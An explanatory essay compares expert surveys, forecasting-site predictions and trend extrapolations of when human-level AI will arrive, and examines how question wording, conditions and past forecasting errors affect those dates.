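In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human teams at AI research during 2027. Two months earlier, the research project AI Impacts published a survey whose respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every human job by 2098. These dates are for different events, and the forecasters asked different people and made different assumptions.

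### The current forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the top AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of its largest round, which drew 2,778 replies in October 2023. The results of the next round are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That survey was done in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

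The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record on scored questions. LEAP's newest dates are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website that scores its users' forecasts and combines them into one. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, covers a small poll by the publication Cybernews. The *State of AI Report 2026* is an annual review of the industry.

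*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's dates for two thresholds. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company has when it would rather keep the AIs that do its research than the best human team working without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

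| Forecast | Date asked | Who answered | Threshold | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers in all | HLMI, as above | 2042 |
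| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | December 2024 | the same survey | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, given arrival before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | superforecasters | as above | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | about 1,800 users | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
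| Metaculus | July 2026 | about 1,900 users | "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, from Playtech | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI equal to a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 (middle answer) |
| *State of AI Report* | 2026 | its authors | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | the authors | SAR, given no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
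| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | the authors | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The Cybernews figure comes from adding up the shares of 103 researchers who gave each answer. 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the total passes half in the third group. Slightly over half of the researchers also said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Without a definition of AGI, nobody will be able to check the *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027" at the end of that year.

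AI Impacts' date of 2042 is close to the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom found in 2012 and 2013, but it is for a harder threshold. AI Impacts kept the name HLMI and raised the bar from most professions to every task, so researchers' opinion has changed more than the two dates suggest.

### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

The 2023 survey shows how much forecasts can depend on the question. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents either the HLMI question or the one about full automation of labour. In both definitions, it told them to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

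A surgeon's job consists of tasks like reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to the patient. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and they can do the surgeon's job. The same goes for any other occupation, so full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI. The respondents put it much later:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
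|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

Nobody answered both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Because the groups were random, the 69-year gap almost certainly comes from differences between the questions rather than differences between the people. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences besides the wording of the definitions.

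One possible reason for the gap is that only the HLMI group had to assume, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, that no major disruption holds science back. This probably explains only part of the gap. Suppose the HLMI group would have given an 80% chance by 2116 under that assumption. Without it, their figure would fall to 50% only if they saw about a 38% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI by that date (0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5).

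The other difference is what people did just before answering. The full-automation group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date than somebody who reads "every task" and thinks of typical tasks.

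Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, offer a simpler explanation: full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That contradicts the survey's own definition, though some respondents may have read it that way. (Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and human researchers directed and checked it.)

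Someone can fairly cite this one survey as showing either that AI researchers give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 or that they don't expect it this century. In the 2024 round, the gap between the two estimates was still 56 years.

### Years first or probabilities first

AI Impacts also asked its timing questions in two forms. It gave half of the respondents probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. It gave the other half years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. In 2023, respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040. For those who supplied probabilities, the 50% date was 34 years away, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Müller and Bostrom had used only the first form, which produces earlier dates.

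Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps involve judgement. The 2016 survey suggests how much the method can affect the date. The median answer for full automation was 100 years, or 2116, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The combined curve gives 2136, though some of that difference may come from mixing the two forms of question.

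Respondents in 2023 also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, which gives a third way to project a date. If someone had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years, the rest would take twenty more at the same speed. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave directly for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation.

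### The conditions attached

LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. An expert who held that view and the median conditional date of 2050 would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Without the condition, the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance would be later.

The 80% is also a forecast about opinion, because the question was whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Earlier, in November 2025, a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the institute had presented similar forecasts, of what panellists would say in 2030, as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. The institute changed the wording of its report.

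Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which matters a great deal for a date so close. A forecaster who gave SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, but saw a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028, would put the overall chance for 2027 at 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which is below even odds. Lifland and colleagues hope there will be a slowdown, and are calling for an industry-wide pause.

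### Thresholds, and the people who answer

Forecasts differ partly because they cover different stages of the same process. An AI researcher may be predicting when a system will first be able to do a job, while an economist may be predicting when such systems will change the labour market. Sarma and colleagues point out that the researcher could predict AGI by 2030 and the economist no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the stages separately. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that capability, which suggests a date in the 2040s.

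Differences in threshold don't fully explain the differences in dates. In December 2024, researchers gave 2042 for AI Impacts' HLMI, which includes physical tasks. Sixteen months later, LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a threshold that covers mainly non-physical work. Their date was later even though their threshold was easier, they had newer information, and the condition on their forecast made the date earlier than it would otherwise have been. They may expect their colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI exists, but it seems more likely that the two groups hold different views.

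People at the leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress than others do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories were. Company staff see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also chose to work there and many would profit from success, so it is hard to know how much weight their optimism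 deserves.

AI Impacts' surveys probably include too few people from this group, because the companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Response rates are also low, at 15% in 2023, according to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 respondents for bias and found that most of the groups they compared had replied at similar rates, but this can't rule out that people with strong views on AGI were more likely to answer.

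A median also hides disagreement within a group. In 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

### Which way have the dates moved?

| 50% chance by | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
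|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The forecast wait, measured from the time of each survey, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

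Some forecasts moved later. The date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in the later rounds put 15 further off and only three closer. They also expected machines to replace truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later than the 2016 respondents did, but to replace AI researchers sooner. Even in the year when the general date moved thirteen years earlier, the forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

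Metaculus users have moved their forecasts further. Sarma and colleagues report that the users' median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By July 2026 it was October 2032. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates at the AI Futures Project, gave only even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029. By November he and all his co-authors thought 2027 likely, mainly because of new estimates of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

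The age of a survey therefore matters more than it used to. The AI Futures Project made its latest forecast revision in under three months, whereas the 2024 survey responses were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The 1,580 researchers who responded might give different answers today.

### Dates for superintelligence

Few surveys directly ask for a date for superintelligence. AI Impacts asks how likely AI is to be vastly better than people at all professions within a given time after HLMI. The median answers in 2023 were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that would mean a 60% chance by 2077. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 10% and 75% in an earlier survey, so AI researchers now expect human-level AI sooner but are no more confident that superintelligence would quickly follow.

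The Cybernews respondents expected a shorter wait overall. About a fifth said superintelligence was six to ten years away, and only one in eight said it was more than 25 years away.

### What surveys and forecasting sites can tell us

Sarma and colleagues consider surveys useful mainly because the respondents know the technology at first hand, and because repeating a question shows how they react to events. But knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, and no expert has a record of correct predictions of AGI. An older analysis of past predictions found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are asked. AI Impacts' latest survey gave 18 years, which falls within that range, though its 2016 survey gave 45 years, well outside it.

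Forecasting sites are updated faster than annual surveys and do well on precise, short-term questions. Their AGI questions need criteria that somebody can check, and these are usually narrower than the general idea, so the dates tend to be too early for human-level AI in the full sense. On sites that use real money, few people want to tie up their savings for decades, so trading on distant events is thin and a rich participant can move the price. A good record on short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term ones. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion.

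Sarma and colleagues add models based on computing power, whose central dates also fall in the 2030s. They argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are not fully independent. Metaculus users can read the surveys and the models, survey respondents can read Metaculus, and all of them have watched the same AI products come out since 2022. If they have all read too much into those products, that would also have moved their dates earlier together.

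## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 computers could still do very few of the jobs people did. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. "A generation" is vague, but it can hardly mean the nearly sixty years since then.

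Simon was too early about narrower goals as well. In 1957 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997, thirty years after their deadline.

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, told their prospective funder that ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" in areas such as machine language use and creativity, according to Obsolete's book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*.

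### How typical were Simon and Minsky?

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by reading several histories of AI and tracing many predictions to their original sources. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much of it the best-known predictions contained. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. Sceptics often cite the early failures as a reason to discount every later date, but only some researchers promised human-level AI within twenty years, and they did so for less than two decades.

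Simon and Minsky were unusually optimistic even for their time. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at adult human level. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports that less than a third expected it by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. The median wait was 50 years, compared with under 30 for Müller and Bostrom's respondents forty years later. Those who chose 1992 were wrong, and those who chose 2022 were probably too early as well.

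### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The best-known analysis of the whole record is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute in California. They examined 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

To compare the 95 forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year. For a range, they used the midpoint, so "between 2030 and 2050" became 2040. For a year given with a 50% probability, they used that year. A few people had predicted AI slightly below or above human level, and they used those dates without adjustment because about as many were below as above.

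Armstrong and Sotala reported that over a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The failed predictions of earlier decades showed much the same pattern as recent ones, and experts and non-experts gave similar dates. If these findings were right, they would suggest that predictors choose a comfortable distance into the future and that knowing about AI doesn't help them predict.

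The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at a date, for example by relying on their own authority, as a column about expertise. They agreed that this was an error. Journalists have kept repeating the finding in a stronger form. *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a Breezy Scroll article about the 2023 survey, cites research from 2012, presumably this study, as showing that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than public opinion. The study could not have shown that even without the error, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future.

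The cluster at 15 to 25 years is better supported, but the predictions behind it are less independent than they appear. In a similar collection, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Grace also suspected that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that predictions of early arrival are more likely to be published.

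Muehlhauser offered a plausible explanation for dates of this kind. When people have no idea how long a technology will take, ten years seems too soon without a clear path to it, and more than fifty seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind, so they choose something in between. He estimated by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about a year every year, as one would expect if people were choosing a number of years from the present rather than a particular date. AI Impacts' surveys since 2016 have not followed this pattern, and their dates for HLMI have instead moved earlier.

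### Forecasts of nearer events

It is too early to score most forecasts of human-level AI, but many people have forecast smaller steps. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher expected AI to translate languages about as well as an amateur by 2024 and to write a good high-school essay by 2026. The translation forecast was roughly right, but ChatGPT was writing passable school essays in late 2022, about four years earlier than forecast. The same researchers expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by 2027 and a retail salesperson's by 2031.

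Forecasters did worse in the years just before ChatGPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted AI's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the best model solved 50.3%.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, reading one another's reasons and revising their numbers. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then,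 and the experts had given it 8.6%.

Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked these results.

A group that paid close attention to AI did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, forecast where things would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

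| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
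| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that raised the starting level to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Some of the forecasts are therefore less impressive than they look. Still, the median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks and too high on one.

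The revenue forecast was the largest miss in money terms. The starting figure was out of date, as revenue at the end of 2024 was really about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion.

### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd co-founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and has forecast for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the previous eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic.

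In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, and AI scored 53% a year before that date.

The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes four times out of five. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures it on software tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median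 superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Todd says AI had reached three hours that same April, with Claude Mythos Preview. METR did not add that model to its chart until 8 May, when the survey was nearly over, so many participants based their forecasts on an outdated figure.

This case also complicates Todd's ranking. The superforecasters gave a slightly higher number than the experts and expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters' reputation for underestimating AI may come mostly from forecasts they made before 2026.

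Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also thought about scores in the wrong way. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a model that goes from 2% to 4% in six months might go from 10% to 20% in a later six months. Anyone who expects it to go from 10% to 12% will be far too slow. (The multiplication has to stop as scores approach 100%.)

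Revenue beat expectations again. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's prediction of $225 billion by the end of the year may turn out too high.

Most forecasters, including Todd, didn't expect AI to have had much effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which has proved correct, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which hasn't come true yet. Some people think AI has started to affect employment. Observer, a New York news site, reports that unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall, and blames AI for doing work that companies used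 to give to beginners, but those figures alone can't show that AI is the cause.

Todd's scorecard is informative about the past eighteen months, but it contains fewer independent results than it seems to. The same few models set the records in mathematics, programming and long tasks, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would be wrong on all three questions. A fast trend also happened to continue during this period. If progress had returned to its earlier, slower speed in 2025, the cautious forecasters might have scored well.

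### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded it

"AI 2027," a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI companies could automate their own research and reach superhuman AI by the end of 2027. It includes enough intermediate figures for people to check its accuracy along the way.

When they graded the scenario themselves in February 2026, they estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as it described, and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. That range is roughly consistent with the slower pace. The scenario takes about 32 months to reach the end of 2027, and at two-thirds of the speed it would take 48 months, ending in April 2029.

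Todd, citing a later update from the group, puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes "AI 2027" one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. At that pace, the scenario would finish between early 2028 and early 2029. These dates are rough, since progress accelerates in the scenario and a small delay in automating research could cause a longer one later. Within a single year, the authors moved their date for superhuman AI research later and then, by November, returned it to 2027.

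The scenario was too slow in at least one respect. Its leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion. Todd adds that the authors meant the scenario as their most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later.

A grade also depends on what the grader measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the "AI 2027" scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes reliably in real research work are far shorter than the scenario projected, and that at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October 2026. If he is right, two-thirds is too generous a grade for practical usefulness, even if it is fair for test scores.

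### The mathematics forecast

The largest apparent error in recent forecasts concerns mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

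The 2054 date was odd even when researchers gave it. In the same survey, their median forecast for HLMI, which would have to outdo people at mathematical research too, was 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since people haven't solved most of these problems either, but they suggest that respondents didn't compare their answers.

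Many of the claims of 2026 still need checking:

- **Navier–Stokes (September).** Mathematicians have not yet formally validated OpenAI's solution. Todd says this could take several years.
- **Hundreds of other open problems (October).** OpenAI released many of these results with proofs that a computer can check, and has said that those without such proofs could contain errors.
- **Ten "major open problems" (August).** Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* attributes this claim to OpenAI itself, which used an internal version of its Astra model.
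- **The Jacobian conjecture (July).** A mathematician at Anthropic announced on social media that Claude Fable had found a counterexample in higher dimensions. A claim like this is much easier to check than a long proof, because a counterexample is a specific set of formulas.
- **The unit distance conjecture (May).** Understanding AI reports as fact that an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called it "arguably the best known problem" in its branch of geometry.

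If the Navier–Stokes proof has a fatal gap, the survey's date for a Millennium problem could still be right. But the forecasters would still have underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics generally, since few of them expected it to settle any well-known conjecture by 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance of a result like the Navier–Stokes one by December 2027. He thought having new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath.

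Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Simon and Newell had expected a computer to prove an important theorem by 1967.

### Company leaders

Some of the dates that AI company leaders predicted have passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), published on an anonymous website, accuses him of postponing the predicted date by a year every January. It treats such forecasts as marketing, but the five predictions it lists are too few and too selectively chosen to measure how accurate company leaders are in general.

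In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this had not happened across the software industry. The forecast was much closer at Anthropic, where Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. That month Amodei also predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, which can be checked in January 2027.

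Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. This rule fits Amodei's claim about code reasonably well, at least inside his own company. It doesn't help with Musk's claim, because it suits products that engineers are already finishing, and nobody knows how much work remains before AI is smarter than everyone.

### Can past errors correct today's dates?

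Adjusting current forecasts for past errors gives very different dates depending on which errors one uses. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI 18 years away. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to take more than four years to score 97% on FrontierMath, but it came within three points of that in about thirteen months. If HLMI arrives four times sooner than forecast, as that score nearly did, the wait falls to four and a half years and HLMI arrives in 2029. Simon, on the other hand, expected machines to do any human work within twenty years, and more than sixty have passed. If AI Impacts' respondents are too optimistic by the same factor of three, HLMI won't arrive before 2078.

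The recent errors are better evidence about present technology, since they concern the kind of systems companies are building now. But Todd was forecasting a test score, while Simon was forecasting something very close to human-level AI, so Simon's error is better evidence about that target. No forecasting record yet provides both kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events a forecaster calls 50% likely happen about half the time.

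The few forecasts of human-level AI that have resolved are mostly statements that it would not come soon. None of the 80 fellows who answered Etzioni's 2016 survey expected superintelligence within ten years. Muehlhauser, also in 2016, confidently expected no human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within ten years. His suggested definition required a machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations. Both forecasts were right, but a person who keeps saying "not in the next ten years" will be right every time until the last decade before HLMI arrives, when a warning would be useful.

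How accurately people forecast benchmark results hasn't so far helped show who is right about human-level AI. Half of the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey expected HLMI by 2030, and Epoch AI found that they predicted the year's results about as well as those who gave later dates. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about HLMI because they disagree about how much the scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades.

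Muehlhauser cites a large review of past technology forecasts, by Mullins (2012), which suggested that extending measured trends usually works better than asking experts for their judgement. The recent misses are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI, people underestimated scores on Cybench partly because they considered how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores. Todd would have done better by continuing the faster trend. In 2016 Muehlhauser placed very little weight on the trends then available for predicting when human-level AI would arrive, because they tracked raw computing power and left out improvements in software, but forecasters now have direct measurements of what AI systems can do.

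## How is a date worked out from the progress of present systems?

Forecasters who extrapolate all do roughly the same calculation. They measure how capable AI systems are now and how fast they are improving, choose a level that would count as human-level AI, and estimate how long AI will take to reach it. They disagree about what to measure. Bostrom used operations per second in 1998. Others have since used the computing power that goes into training a system, the length of the tasks it can complete, or a combined score on dozens of tests.

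### Computing power: Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

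Bostrom had asked when a computer would match the brain's speed, while Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a system that matched the brain's abilities. OpenAI had used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time.

Nobody knew how many operations human-level ability would take, so Cotra used several guesses from biology, which is why people call the report "bio anchors". One very high guess was the total computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. The central guesses assumed a network about as powerful as a human brain and varied the length of the tasks it had to learn, from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI, she put 90% of her weight on these and the other biological guesses, and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

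She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford by multiplying three trends: growing budgets, the falling price of computation, and better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. Forecasters call the product effective compute. She compared it year by year with the range of possible requirements and got a median date of about 2050.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander points out that Cotra's date hardly changes if one keeps only the most plausible of her anchors. Many critics attacked the anchors, and estimates based on the brain do vary enormously. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) lists some with dates from about 2019 to 2087. But Cotra's large mistake was about speed. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the growth still needed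 at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, which takes about 22 years at the rate she expected and less than 12 at the real one.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, about 30% a year, partly because researchers can't directly optimise something that nobody has built yet. The actual figure for leading AI systems was about 200% a year. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones, and she described her estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the report.

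In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which gave a date of 2043. When John Crox later put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030. Cotra had already moved her own estimate to about 2040 in 2022. In early 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

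### METR's time horizon

METR measures what AI systems can do, so its forecasts don't require a guess about how much computation human-level ability takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

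Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) became the task's length. Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%.

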